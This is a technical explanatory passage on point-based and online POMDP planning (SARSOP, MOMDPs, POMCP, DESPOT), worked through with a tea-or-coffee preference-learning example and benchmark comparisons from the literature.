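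The difference can be much larger. Suppose the assistant can also ask twenty yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with drinks, and the person always answers them truthfully. For each question, the assistant may have heard yes, heard no, or not asked, which multiplies the number of reachable beliefs by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. An optimal assistant never asks any of these questions, so it still reaches only five beliefs.

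### Why a small cover helps

The number of states is a poor measure of how hard a POMDP is for a point-based solver. *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, by Hsu, Lee and Rong, opens with the laser-tag problem, Tag. It has 870 states, yet solvers were finding good policies for it in under a minute. Hsu and colleagues sampled its reachable beliefs and found that they span at least 860 dimensions, so the solvers' speed can't be explained by the beliefs occupying only a few dimensions.

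They proposed the covering number as a better measure. The δ-covering number of a set, C(δ), is the smallest number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the set, with distance measured as in the PBVI error bound. Similar beliefs have similar optimal values, because V\* can change by at most R_max × δ / (1 − γ) over a distance of δ, where R_max is now the largest reward in absolute value. The optimal value at the centre of a ball therefore approximates the optimal value everywhere in that ball.

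Their first theorem says that a planner can estimate V\*(b₀) to within any error ε in time polynomial in the covering number of R(b₀). The proof describes a search through the tree of beliefs that can follow b₀. Whenever the search meets a belief within δ of one it has already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses the old value and turns back. Each level of the tree adds an error of at most γ × R_max × δ / (1 − γ), and errors from deeper levels shrink by a factor of γ per step, so the error at the root is at most

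γ × R_max × δ / (1 − γ)² + γʰ × R_max / (1 − γ)

where h is the depth of the search. Choosing δ and h so that each term equals ε/2 gives a running time proportional to h × C(δ/2)², if one treats the numbers of states, actions and observations as constants. For the drinks problem with ε = 1, h is 131 and the balls have a radius of only 0.00003. Fewer than twenty of them still cover all the reachable beliefs, because the beliefs bunch together near certainty.

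This theorem doesn't help with the twenty irrelevant questions, which make R(b₀) enormous while R\*(b₀) stays small. Hsu and colleagues prove that approximating V\*(b₀) is NP-hard even when R\*(b₀) is small. Their proof uses a searcher looking for a target that is equally likely to be at any point of a network. If some route passes through every point exactly once and returns to its start, following it is the best policy, and the searcher passes through only about as many beliefs as there are points. But deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

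The difficulty disappears if the planner is given a list of beliefs that covers R\*(b₀) and lies inside it. The planner then performs backups only at those beliefs. If an action can lead to a belief far from all of them, the planner gives that action a value of minus infinity, since no optimal policy reaches such a belief. The running time grows with the square of the list's length. The hard part is therefore finding the right beliefs, which SARSOP does by heuristic sampling, with no guarantee of speed in the worst case.

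### An upper bound as well as a lower one

Like PBVI and Perseus, SARSOP stores α-vectors, and the highest value they give at a belief is a lower bound on the optimal value at that belief. The initial vectors can come from policies that repeat one action forever. For the drinks problem, these are (10, −20) for serving tea, (−20, 10) for serving coffee and (−20, −20) for asking endlessly, so the lower bound at a belief of 0.5 is −5.

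SARSOP also keeps an upper bound on the optimal value. It can initialize this bound by solving the MDP in which the agent sees the whole state, since extra information can't reduce what an optimal agent earns. An assistant that already knew the person's preference would serve the right drink at once and earn 10, so the initial upper bound is 10 at every belief, including 0.5.

Vectors would not work for the upper bound, because adding a vector to a maximum can only raise it. SARSOP instead stores pairs of a belief and an upper bound on its value, and interpolates between them. The interpolation is safe because V\* is convex, so it never rises above a straight line drawn between two points that are themselves on or above it. Finding the tightest interpolation requires a linear program, and SARSOP uses a cheaper method called the sawtooth approximation. Let U₀(b) be the average of the corner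 values, weighted by b. For each stored pair (bᵢ, vᵢ) the solver computes

U₀(b) + c × (vᵢ − U₀(bᵢ))

where c is the smallest ratio b(s) / bᵢ(s) over the states to which bᵢ gives some probability. It then takes the lowest result over all the stored pairs. If the upper bound at 0.5 falls from 10 to 8.5, for example, then c is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3 at a belief of 0.85, and the bound there falls to 10 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 9.55.

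### Choosing the next belief

SARSOP arranges its sampled beliefs in a tree with b₀ at the root. It adds new beliefs by following a single path down from the root. At each belief, it chooses the action with the highest upper bound, and then the observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds at the root. It estimates this contribution by multiplying each observation's probability by the gap at the belief that follows.

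This rule comes from HSVI2, the second version of heuristic search value iteration, which Smith and Simmons presented in their 2005 conference paper *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*. Their earlier paper, *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, explains why the solver should choose the action with the highest upper bound. If that action is actually poor, exploring it lowers its upper bound until another action has a higher one. A solver that chose the action with the highest lower bound could stay with a poor action forever, because further work can only raise that bound.

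When SARSOP reaches the end of a path, it backs up the beliefs on that path, from the deepest to the root. Each backup adds an α-vector to the lower bound, computed as in PBVI, and a belief-value pair to the upper bound.

In the drinks problem, the bounds at belief 0.5 start at −5 and 10. Serving either drink is worth exactly −5. Asking leads to a belief of 0.85 or 0.15, where the lower bound is 5.5 and the upper bound is 10. The value of asking therefore lies between −1 + 0.95 × 5.5 = 4.225 and −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5. After one backup, the lower bound for asking is higher than the value of serving, so SARSOP can prune "serve now" at this belief. Pruning an action also removes every sampled belief beneath it in the tree. Here that is only the end state, but in a larger problem it could be thousands of beliefs.

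Suppose the next path goes one step further, to 0.85. With the new vector for 0.5, asking again at 0.85 is worth at least 6.46. Serving tea there is worth only 5.5, so SARSOP can prune that action as well.

| | Bounds at 0.5 | Bounds at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −5 to 10 | 5.5 to 10 |
| After a backup at 0.5 | 4.225 to 8.5 | 5.5 to 9.55 |
| After backups at 0.85 and then 0.5 | 4.68 to 7.37 | 6.46 to 8.07 |
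| Optimal value | 5.41 | 6.75 |

When a later path arrives at 0.97, serving tea is worth more than the upper bound for asking, so the path serves the drink and ends. No path ever goes on to a lead of three. The sample consists of the five beliefs that an optimal assistant can hold, and SARSOP has found them without knowing the optimal policy in advance. (HSVI2 would stop in the same places, since it makes the same choices.)

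The gap between the two bounds at the root also limits how far the current policy can fall short of the optimum, as Smith and Simmons prove for HSVI. After two short paths that gap is 2.69, whereas the PBVI formula gave a bound of 131 for a larger sample on the same problem. On hard problems the gap may stay wide even when the policy is good. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, notes that on most realistic robot problems solvers stop before reaching their target gap. If the model of the person is wrong, the gap does not reveal the error, because both bounds come from that model.

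Optimism should also help the household robot find the ten-step route to the kitchen counter that random exploration fails to find. If the robot can see its own position and learns nothing along the way, there are only about fifty combinations of position and action to try. Each time a path includes a wasted step, the backup lowers the upper bound for that step, so later paths avoid it.

### Ending a path

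HSVI2 ends a path at depth t once the gap between the bounds is at most ε × γ⁻ᵗ, where ε is the target gap at the root. A wider gap is acceptable deeper in the tree because each backup on the way up multiplies it by at most γ. With γ at 0.95, the gap at a belief fourteen steps down can be about 2ε.

Kurniawati and colleagues found this test inadequate on its own. A smaller target requires deeper paths, and the number of reachable beliefs grows with depth much faster than the number of optimally reachable ones. Short paths keep the sample closer to R\*(b₀), but some large rewards lie deep in the tree. SARSOP therefore uses selective deep sampling, which continues a path when doing so seems likely to raise the lower bound at the root. It prioritizes the lower bound because one good action is enough to raise it, and the improvement then spreads quickly towards the root. The upper bound at a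 belief falls only after the solver has lowered the bounds of all the actions that look best there.

To decide whether to continue, SARSOP predicts the optimal value of the new belief. It groups beliefs by their initial upper bound and their entropy, a measure of how uncertain they are, and uses the average value of the beliefs already in the group. If the group is empty, it uses the initial upper bound. In the drinks problem, 0.85 and 0.15 have the same entropy and fall into the same group, so the solver uses its value estimate for one to predict the value of the other. Here the two optimal values are equal because the problem is symmetrical.

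SARSOP compares the prediction with a target that it passes down the path. After the first backup in the drinks example, the lower bound at the root is 4.225. For asking to beat that, the belief after an answer of "tea" must be worth more than L, where

4.225 = −1 + 0.95 × (0.5 × L + 0.5 × 5.5)

The last 5.5 is the current lower bound after an answer of "coffee". Solving for L gives 5.5. If 0.85 belongs to an empty group, its predicted value is 10, so the path continues. A wrong prediction could make a path very long, so the solver ends even a promising path once the gap falls to half of HSVI2's limit.

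When the prediction doesn't meet the target, SARSOP ends the path if the gap is within HSVI2's limit, or if the upper bound at the belief is already too low to keep the root's gap above ε. The solver computes this second threshold as it moves down the path, using the bounds of other actions and observations along the way. Under the second condition, a path can end at a belief whose value is still quite uncertain.

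### Pruning

Backups take longer when there are more α-vectors, so SARSOP prunes them in two steps. It first prunes the sampled beliefs. If the upper bound for one action at a belief is below the lower bound for another, it removes everything beneath the worse action. This may remove a belief that an optimal policy can reach by a different route, but the solver can find it again on that route. SARSOP then discards a vector if others are at least as good over the remaining sampled beliefs, which stand in for R\*(b₀), whereas earlier solvers usually required this over the whole belief space.

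An agent following an approximate plan may drift slightly away from the sampled beliefs and reach one where a discarded vector would have been best. Kurniawati and colleagues therefore require the better vector at a sampled belief to remain better at every belief within a small distance δ. They set δ to 0.01 for the two largest problems and 0.0001 for the rest.

A margin of 0.01 would not have saved the vector for serving tea when Perseus had sampled only 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85, because serving tea becomes better than asking again only above about 0.89. SARSOP keeps the vector because its paths follow the person's answers. Once it has narrowed the gap at 0.5, the gap at 0.97 contributes more to the root, so it samples a path that reaches 0.97.

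### Six robot tasks

Kurniawati and colleagues compared SARSOP with HSVI2, which they regarded as the best point-based solver of the time. They ran both on the same computer, using the latest HSVI2 software from its original author. For each task, they estimated the best achievable reward from long preliminary runs, then gave each solver up to two hours to reach it.

Tag is one of the six tasks. In another, Underwater Navigation, a vehicle crosses a map with rocks near its destinations and can determine its position only along the top and bottom edges. In Grasping, a two-fingered robot arm locates a block by touch. In Integrated Exploration, a robot doesn't know which bridges are still usable after a flood. In Rock Sample, a rover tries to collect valuable rocks, which it can check from a distance with a noisy sensor. In Homecare, a robot follows an elderly person around the house and earns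 a reward for arriving in time when the person presses a call button.

| Task | States | SARSOP | HSVI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater Navigation | 2,653 | 722.59 in 72 s | 721.45 in 720 s |
| Grasping | 1,253 | 320.00 in 8 s | 319.88 in 60 s |
| Integrated Exploration | 15,517 | 1.58 million in 5,400 s | 1.43 million in 7,200 s |
| Rock Sample | 12,545 | 21.27 in 400 s | 21.27 in 250 s |
| Tag | 870 | −6.13 in 6 s | −6.40 in 7,200 s |
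| Homecare | 5,408 | 16.86 in 960 s | 16.88 in 2,880 s |

SARSOP reached a similar reward to HSVI2 three to ten times as fast on three tasks, and on two others HSVI2 never matched SARSOP's reward. The Tag result is less dramatic than it looks, because HSVI2 had a policy worth −7.43 after six seconds and gained only about one more point in the rest of the two hours. Underwater Navigation is more informative for preference learning. Its best policy makes a detour to gain information, but a heuristic that assumes the vehicle knows its position prefers the direct route. SARSOP found a good policy ten times as fast as HSVI2 on this task. In preference learning, an upper bound that assumes the person's goal is known is misleading in the same way until backups correct it.

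HSVI2 did better than SARSOP on Rock Sample. Kurniawati and colleagues attribute this to masking, which computes an α-vector's entries only for states with nonzero probability at the current belief. The rover always knows where it is, so most entries are unnecessary. Without masking, HSVI2 had reached only 18.98 after 400 seconds. They left masking out of SARSOP because it helps less when movement and sensing are noisy, which they considered more common for robots.

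However, learning a hidden preference is more like Rock Sample. The rover sees its surroundings, a rock's value changes only when the rover samples it, and checking a rock is much like asking a question. An assistant using SARSOP would benefit from the advantage HSVI2 had.

### A visible world with a hidden goal

A mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP) makes this advantage more systematic. It is a POMDP whose state has two parts, a visible x and a hidden y. In *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, Ong, Png and colleagues write the agent's belief as the pair (x, b_Y), where b_Y is a probability distribution over y alone. In an assistance POMDP, x is the state of the world and y is the reward parameter θ.

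Suppose a kitchen has 1,000 possible visible states and its owner has one of 10 possible goals. As an ordinary POMDP, this problem has 10,000 states, so each belief and each α-vector has 10,000 entries. But the assistant can see the kitchen, so at any moment all but ten entries in its belief are zero. The MOMDP form keeps only those ten entries and a label for the visible state. It replaces one 10,000-dimensional space with 1,000 separate spaces of 10 dimensions each.

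By the argument of Hsu and colleagues, the δ-covering number of the reachable beliefs is at most 1,000 × (10/δ)¹⁰. With δ = 0.1, this bound is 10²³, compared with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ from the same argument without a visible part. A solver still couldn't visit 10²³ balls, but this is only an upper limit, and the beliefs that actually arise may need far fewer.

The solver now keeps a separate set of α-vectors, Γ(x), for each visible state, and the value function becomes

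V(x, b_Y) = max over α in Γ(x) of b_Y · α

Building a vector is faster by a factor of |X|, the number of visible states. Pruning improves too, because the solver can discard a vector that is useless in just one of the small spaces. But a backup in one visible state yields no values for the others. If the same plan suits many visible states, each backup may be more useful in the ordinary form.

Ong and colleagues put SARSOP into this form and compared it with the original. Both versions reached about the same reward on the tasks below.

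| Task | Visible × hidden states | MOMDP form | Original SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, 29 positions | 30 × 29 | 4.7 s | 16.5 s |
| Tag, 55 positions | 56 × 55 | 19 s | 736 s |
| Rock Sample, 8 rocks | 50 × 256 | 160 s | 1,061 s |
| Rock Sample, 10 rocks | 101 × 1,024 | 318 s | 1,589 s |
| Underwater vehicle in 3-D | 96 × 141 | 112 s | 3,463 s |

On a version of Rock Sample with 11 rocks and almost 250,000 states, the original SARSOP ran out of memory after reaching a reward of 21.56. The MOMDP form passed that reward in 103 seconds and eventually reached 22.48. On a slightly larger version, it computed vectors for only about 60% of the rover's positions, because good policies avoided the others.

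The form may still work in a real kitchen, which is not perfectly visible, if the remaining uncertainty about the world is small. Ong and colleagues tested a version of Tag in which the robot sensed its own position correctly only 10% of the time and otherwise registered a neighbouring square. They planned as if the position were visible, then had the robot keep a full belief while it acted. The resulting policy scored −12.53 after 1.5 seconds of planning, against −12.59 after 176 seconds for SARSOP on the full problem. They warn against treating the opponent's position as visible, because the robot has to resolve that uncertainty. Treating a person's goal as visible would be a mistake for the same reason.

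The MOMDP form has become standard. The main solver in the National University of Singapore's released SARSOP software has used it since September 2009, and researchers still apply it to new problems. *Learning to Trust* (2025) uses it for an agent that receives suggestions from a source whose reliability is hidden. Others have used SARSOP to plan for robots that infer what type of person they are working with.

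The form helps most when the world is large and the list of goals is short, because every α-vector has one entry for each value of θ. If θ records twenty independent yes-or-no preferences, each vector has more than a million entries, and the solver needs a set of vectors for every visible state where it plans. Kurniawati describes memory as a major obstacle for solvers that compute the whole policy in advance. A solver that plans only for the current belief needs much less memory.

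## POMCP: planning by simulation from the current belief

A solver that computes its whole policy in advance prepares for many situations that the agent never meets. An online solver plans from the agent's current belief for a second or so, then plans again after the agent takes one action. The best-known online solver is Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP), which *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) tested on problems with up to about 10⁵⁶ states. POMCP simulates many possible futures and averages their total rewards, without using α-vectors or summing over the state space.

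The only model POMCP needs is a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward, drawn with the right probabilities. For an assistant, the simulator must also simulate the person by drawing their next action from πᴴ, given θ and the situation. Writing a program that acts like a cook may be much easier than listing the probability of everything a cook might do, which SARSOP requires. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) describes SARSOP as the solver that online solvers are usually compared against on small and medium problems. SARSOP is also the only solver in that paper's comparison that requires explicit probabilities.

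### One simulation

POMCP builds a tree in which each node is a history, meaning a sequence of actions and observations such as "asked, heard tea, asked, heard coffee". The root is the agent's real history so far. For each history h the tree stores a count N(h) of the simulations that have passed through it, the average return V(h) of those simulations, and the states they were in at the time. It stores a count and an average for each action as well, written N(ha) and V(ha). A simulation runs as follows:

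1. Sample a state from the current belief.
2. While the history is in the tree, choose an action by the UCB1 rule below, pass the state and the action to the simulator, and move to the branch for the observation that comes back.
3. On reaching a history that is not in the tree, add one node for it.
4. Continue from there with a rollout, which chooses actions by a simple policy, often at random, until the episode ends or discounting makes further rewards negligible.
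5. Go back up the path and update every count and average with the discounted return.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return at the root and receives a real observation. The node for that action and observation becomes the new root and keeps its subtree, and POMCP deletes the rest of the tree.

The rule in step 2 comes from the study of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best and machines that may only have been unlucky. UCB1 picks the action with the highest value of

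V(ha) + c × √(ln N(h) / N(ha))

The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the search tries an action more often and grows slowly while the search tries other actions. An untried action has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every action once before repeating any. The constant c scales the bonus. Silver and Veness set it to the highest return in trial runs with c = 0 minus the lowest return in trial rollouts. Using UCB1 at every node of a search tree is called UCT, which was successful in fully observable games such as Go before POMCP.

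POMCP samples a state only at the root and doesn't calculate beliefs during the search, yet every node ends up with approximately the right belief. Suppose that half of the simulated people want tea. Those who want tea answer "tea" 85% of the time, and the others answer "tea" 15% of the time. About 85% of the simulations that reach the node "asked, heard tea" therefore contain a person who wants tea, which matches the probability given by Bayes' rule.

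### Particles, and how they run out

POMCP represents its belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles. To update them after a real action and observation, it picks a particle at random, simulates the action from it, and keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. It repeats this until it has enough particles. Suppose the tea-or-coffee assistant starts with 500 particles for each drink, asks, and hears "tea". A tea particle produces a matching observation 85% of the time and a coffee particle 15% of the time, so about 2,000 attempts yield 1,000 new particles, of which about 850 are for tea. The search has already run many such simulations, so the particles stored at the new root of the search tree can serve as the new belief.

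The number of attempts is inversely proportional to the probability of the real observation. If that probability is one in a million, 1,000 matching particles take about a billion attempts. Continuous observations almost never match exactly, and a later variant, POMCPOW, handles them differently. The usual alternative is to keep every simulated state and weight it by the probability of the real observation in that state. Silver and Veness did not use weights because the unweighted method needs only a simulator.

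A hidden state that never changes is harder for POMCP to track. In the game of Battleship, the enemy ships stay where they are, so simulating a shot cannot produce an arrangement of ships that was not already among the particles. Each real result eliminates the arrangements that contradict it, and copies of the remaining ones replace them. If every result had a probability of 0.7, only about one of 1,000 distinct arrangements would remain after 20 shots, and the true arrangement would probably never have been among the 1,000. This problem is called particle deprivation, and it can also affect beliefs about a person's unchanging preference.

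Silver and Veness use reinvigoration to keep the belief from running out of particles. After each real step, they add new particles by randomly altering existing ones, with one new particle for every 16 simulations in the search. In Battleship, an alteration can swap two ships of different sizes or move up to four ships, and the new particle is kept only if the arrangement is legal. Each new problem needs its own hand-designed alterations.

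If no particle can produce the real observation, the belief collapses. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) compares POMCP with SARSOP on problems where some data are missing. Whenever POMCP's belief collapsed, the experimenters gave it the true belief to keep it competitive, but a robot in somebody's kitchen would not have that help.

### POMCP on the drinks problem

Suppose the rollouts choose among asking, serving tea and serving coffee with equal probability. A random rollout ignores the person's answers, so when it eventually serves a drink it averages −5, and it usually wastes some questions first. Its value W satisfies

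W = ⅔ × (−5) + ⅓ × (−1 + 0.95 × W)

which gives W ≈ −5.37. Asking and then following a random rollout is worth −1 + 0.95 × (−5.37), or about −6.1. Serving either drink at once is worth −5. The early simulations therefore suggest that the assistant should guess, although asking is really worth 5.41.

The estimate for asking improves once the tree contains nodes for the two answers. After "tea", serving tea averages 5.5, serving coffee −15.5 and asking again −6.1. If the search tried all three equally often, the node would still average −5.37, but UCB1 chooses the best one more and more often. The estimate for asking exceeds the estimate for guessing when about 40% of the simulations through each answer node serve the drink the person named. The exploration constant c is 30 here because returns range from −20 to 10. If every action always produced its average return, UCB1 would choose the named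 drink in about three-quarters of the first 50 simulations at each answer node. After 100 simulations that begin by asking, the estimate for asking would then be about 1.

The bonus keeps the search from abandoning asking before that. After 100 simulations, including 30 of asking, the bonus for asking is 30 × √(ln 100 / 30), or about 11.8, so the initial disadvantage of 1.1 hardly matters. Without the bonus, one unlucky rollout could rule out asking. In this problem, every simulation that ends with the wrong drink returns exactly −20, however many questions precede it. If the first simulation of asking returned −20 and serving tea had ever returned 10, the average for serving tea would stay above −20 forever, and the search would never ask again.

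The second question takes longer to discover. With a lead of one, serving is worth 5.5, and the value of asking again depends on how much of the tree below it the search has worked out:

| What happens after the second question | Value of asking again |
|---|---|
| Random rollouts after either answer | −6.10 |
| Serve if the answers agree; random rollout if they cancel | 4.14 |
| Serve if they agree; if they cancel, ask once more and obey | 6.46 |

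A second question is better than serving only in the last case. The search therefore can't estimate the second question's value correctly until it has found that a third is worthwhile in the branch where the first two answers cancel. That branch has the same belief as the root, 0.5, and simulations from the root have already shown that asking is good at that belief. But POMCP's tree has a separate node for each history, even when the beliefs match, so POMCP has to re-estimate the value of asking in each branch. It also averages over all its simulations, including the early ones that deliberately served the wrong drink, so its estimates are lower than the value of the best plan it has found.

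A better rollout policy removes most of the difficulty. If rollouts serve whichever drink leads and ask when neither does, the average return for asking is 4.225 from the first simulation. Silver and Veness add this kind of knowledge through "preferred actions". Rollouts choose only among these actions, and each one starts in the tree with a high value, as if ten simulations had already produced it.

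### Convergence and its price

Silver and Veness prove that, for a suitable c, the search's value estimate V(h) converges in probability to the optimal value for every history h that can follow the current one. The bias of this estimate shrinks in proportion to log N(h) / N(h). Their proof treats each history as a state of an ordinary MDP, in which the next history depends only on the current history and the action. A policy has the same value in this MDP as in the POMDP, and sampling a state at the root and simulating forward produces each history with the same probability as the MDP does. The search is therefore equivalent to UCT on a fully observable problem, so the existing convergence proof for UCT applies.

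The theorem assumes that the search starts from the exact belief and can run unlimited simulations. Silver and Veness state it for a finite horizon and cite the original UCT work for the extension to an infinite one. Particles only approximate the exact belief, though the approximation converges to it as their number grows. The simulator must also be accurate, because if it models the person incorrectly, more simulations only bring the assistant closer to the best policy for that incorrect model.

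Convergence can be extremely slow. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives an example in which an agent can stop or continue at each of D steps. With D = 16, stopping at once earns 15/16, and each further step reduces the reward for stopping by 1/16, until it reaches zero. An agent that continues all 16 times earns 1. Simulations that continue for a few steps and then stop earn less than those that stop at once, so the search keeps choosing to stop early. The bonus for continuing grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits, and the search can reach each level of the tree only by continuing at the level above.

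Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof. Their inequalities imply that for D = 16, UCT needs more than 10⁷⁵⁰⁰ simulations before it first finds the reward of 1. A complete binary tree of that depth has only 65,536 paths, so a program could try them all. (The paper's own examples give even larger numbers, apparently because they use natural logarithms where the formulas use base 2.) The bounds get worse as D grows. Orseau and Munos also prove a similar but weaker result for the tree search in AlphaGo and its successors. Coquelin and Munos explain that UCB1's bonus comes from a bound for rewards drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Inside a tree, the rewards at a node change as the search changes its choices further down, so that bound may not hold.

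A simple problem can produce this behaviour. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes a person who has to cross a dark bridge with ten positions. Each step has a reward of −1, and calling for rescue has a reward of −20 minus the distance already covered. The person gets no observations on the way, so a policy is a list of actions, and there are fewer than 3¹¹ to check. The best policy is to keep walking, which scores −7.40. POMCP, with rollouts that call for rescue immediately, scored −20.00. Every step forward lowered the reward for the rescue at the end of the rollout, so stepping back and calling for help scored better in the simulations. Raising c did not help much. A robot that must walk ten steps to see what is on the kitchen counter could have the same problem if its rollouts rarely got that far.

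### Rocks, ships and ghosts

POMCP did well with a few seconds of search per action on most of the problems that Silver and Veness tried. They ran each test 1,000 times, or for up to 12 hours of computation. Their main baseline used the same particles and rollouts but no tree. It divided its simulations equally among the legal actions and chose the action with the highest average return, so comparing it with POMCP shows what the tree adds.

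The first problem was Rock Sample, in which a rover has to find out which rocks are valuable. With preferred actions and one second per action, POMCP scored 20.71 on a 7 × 7 grid with 8 rocks, compared with 9.46 for rollouts alone and about 21.4 for the best earlier solvers. On an 11 × 11 grid with 11 rocks it scored 20.01, and with four seconds per action it matched SARSOP's score after 1,000 seconds of planning in advance. The largest version had 15 rocks and more than seven million states, too many for the earlier solvers. POMCP scored 15.32 on it, compared with 7.56 for rollouts alone. Unlike POMCP, the earlier solvers were also given the problem already broken down into separate variables.

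Battleship on a 10 × 10 grid has about 10¹⁸ states. The agent chooses among 100 squares to fire at and learns only whether each shot hits. Ships may not touch, even diagonally, so some squares can be ruled out during play. POMCP sank all the ships more than 50 moves sooner on average than random firing, and more than 25 moves sooner than random firing that avoided the ruled-out squares. When Silver and Veness didn't program POMCP to rule out these squares, it inferred them from its simulations and did almost as well, but needed more simulations. Rollouts alone did nearly as well as the full tree search, because one shot is rarely much better than another and the returns vary a great deal.

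The last problem is a version of PacMan with about 10⁵⁶ states, in which the player cannot see the whole maze. The player receives ten yes-or-no signals, such as whether a ghost is in view to the north or food is close enough to smell. With preferred actions, POMCP averaged more than 300 points, compared with 230 for rollouts alone. Without them, the averages were 260 and 130. The charts for this game and Battleship extend to about 100,000 simulations per action, and those for Rock Sample to about a million.

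A large state count does not necessarily make planning hard. The belief in PacMan is spread over an enormous number of arrangements of food and ghosts, but the player has only four actions, and a few thousand sampled arrangements are enough to tell a safe corridor from a dangerous one. Likewise, a large Θ need not be a problem in itself for an assistant. Planning becomes hard when the right action depends on details of θ that a sample is likely to miss, or when learning those details takes a long sequence of actions.

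### DESPOT: a fixed set of scenarios

Ye and colleagues designed DESPOT (Determinized Sparse Partially Observable Tree) to avoid UCT's worst case while keeping the advantages of sampling. POMCP draws new random outcomes for every simulation, whereas DESPOT draws K scenarios at the start of each decision. A scenario is a starting state and a sequence of random numbers that determines every later chance event. In the drinks problem, a scenario might specify that the person wants tea, answers the first question correctly and the second wrongly. Within a scenario, any list of actions leads to exactly one outcome.

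The solver then looks for the policy that does best on average over these scenarios. The policy can depend only on the observations, not on which scenario is the real one. A full tree of depth D has on the order of (|A| × |O|)ᴰ nodes, but a tree restricted to K scenarios has only about |A|ᴰ × K, because most observations never occur in them. Ye and colleagues used 500 scenarios for most problems and 100 for PacMan.

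Even this tree is usually too large to build, so DESPOT explores only part of it, using a lower and an upper bound at each node to decide where to search, much as SARSOP does. The lower bound starts from a default policy, which serves the same purpose as POMCP's rollouts. Backups take the maximum over actions instead of averaging over everything the search has tried, so one good plan deep in the tree can raise the value at the root immediately. On the dark bridge, DESPOT used the same discouraging default policy as POMCP and still found the best route.

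A small set of scenarios brings a new risk. Suppose there are only four in the drinks problem. The first answer is correct in all of them with probability 0.85⁴, or about 52%. The solver would then value asking once and obeying at 8.5 instead of 4.225, and would see no reason to ask a second question. Ye and colleagues call this overfitting and counter it by maximizing

V̂(π) − λ × |π|

where V̂(π) is the policy's average return over the scenarios, |π| is the number of decision points in its tree, and λ is a constant. A large policy has to earn its size. They prove that if a good policy with |π| decision points exists, a number of scenarios proportional to |π| × ln(|π| × |A| × |O|) is enough to find one nearly as good. In the worst case the required number is exponential.

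One example of overfitting is a treasure hunter whose vehicle has a 50% chance of serious damage on each move, so the best policy is to stay put. A noisy sensor reports the value of the treasure. When the treasure has two possible values, the solver always stays. With 50 possible values, 500 scenarios leave about ten for each reading, and fewer once some have split off after a move. Damage is often underrepresented in samples this small, so the solver chose to drive on in about half of its decisions. The average score was −6.06 without the penalty and 0, the optimum, with it.

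The penalty can discourage the solver from asking questions, because asking adds decision points. Asking once and obeying the answer requires three decision points, one for the question and one after each possible answer, while serving immediately requires one. Using the true values, the solver would stop asking if λ were above about 4.6. Ye and colleagues chose λ for each problem by testing values from 0 to 10, and the best value was never more than 0.1.

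DESPOT and POMCP were compared with one second of planning time per action. The table also shows POMCP's original scores and those of SARSOP, which planned in advance.

| Problem | States | POMCP, 2010 | POMCP, re-run | DESPOT | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 870 | – | −7.14 | −6.23 | −6.03 |
| Laser Tag | 4,830 | – | −19.58 | −8.45 | – |
| Rock Sample, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 20.71 | 16.80 | 20.93 | 21.47 |
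| Rock Sample, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 20.01 | 18.10 | 21.75 | 21.56 |
| Rock Sample, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | 15.32 | 12.23 | 18.64 | – |
| PacMan | about 10⁵⁶ | over 300 | 294 | 318 | – |

DESPOT outscored POMCP on every problem, but not all of the difference comes from the search. POMCP's rollouts can use only the history, while DESPOT's default policy can also use the sampled states, and Ye and colleagues say that this partly explains the result on Tag. In Laser Tag, where the robot does not know its own position, they gave POMCP a simpler rollout policy than before. Rock Sample is stronger evidence for DESPOT's search, because its default policy there, driving east, was weaker than POMCP's. POMCP's re-run scores are also well below those published in 2010. Ye and colleagues enforced the time limit strictly and suggest that differences in settings and computers may be responsible. Compared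 with the 2010 scores, DESPOT's lead almost disappears with 8 rocks but remains clear with 15.

DESPOT depends on its bounds as well. On Tag, a default policy of always moving north scored −19.80 on its own. With this default policy, DESPOT scored −6.27 when its upper bound came from the MDP in which the target is visible, but only −15.29 when its upper bound used no knowledge of the problem. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that UCT is simpler to implement and can be faster because it needs no bounds.

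### What recent users report

POMCP remains a common baseline, and *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) still describes it as widely adopted. Researchers who compare a new method with POMCP have an incentive to find faults in POMCP, but several recent papers making such comparisons report the same faults.

POMCP can struggle when rewards are rare. Conway, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *POrTAL*, simulated a robot that has to find a cup, a plate and a box in an office and put the cup and plate in the box. If the only signal is a reward of −1 for each action until the task is done, few random rollouts reach the end, and the search has little basis for choosing between actions. To make POMCP a usable baseline, Conway and colleagues gave it an extra reward of 1 for finding an object or completing part of the task, and 0.1 for each use of its sensors. An optimal planner needs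 no such bonus for gathering information, but a search that stops after a few seconds may not find the optimal policy, and the designer then has to choose the size of the bonus.

Conway and colleagues also criticize POMCP for trying every action at each new node before concentrating on the good ones. Their planner, POrTAL, samples a state, computes a complete plan as if that state were known, and adds the whole plan to the tree. When some object locations were much more likely than others, POrTAL with four seconds per action needed fewer steps than POMCP with sixteen. POMCP did better in some of the most uncertain settings, where each object had many equally likely locations. An assistant that knows almost nothing about a person's wishes may face a problem closer to those settings.

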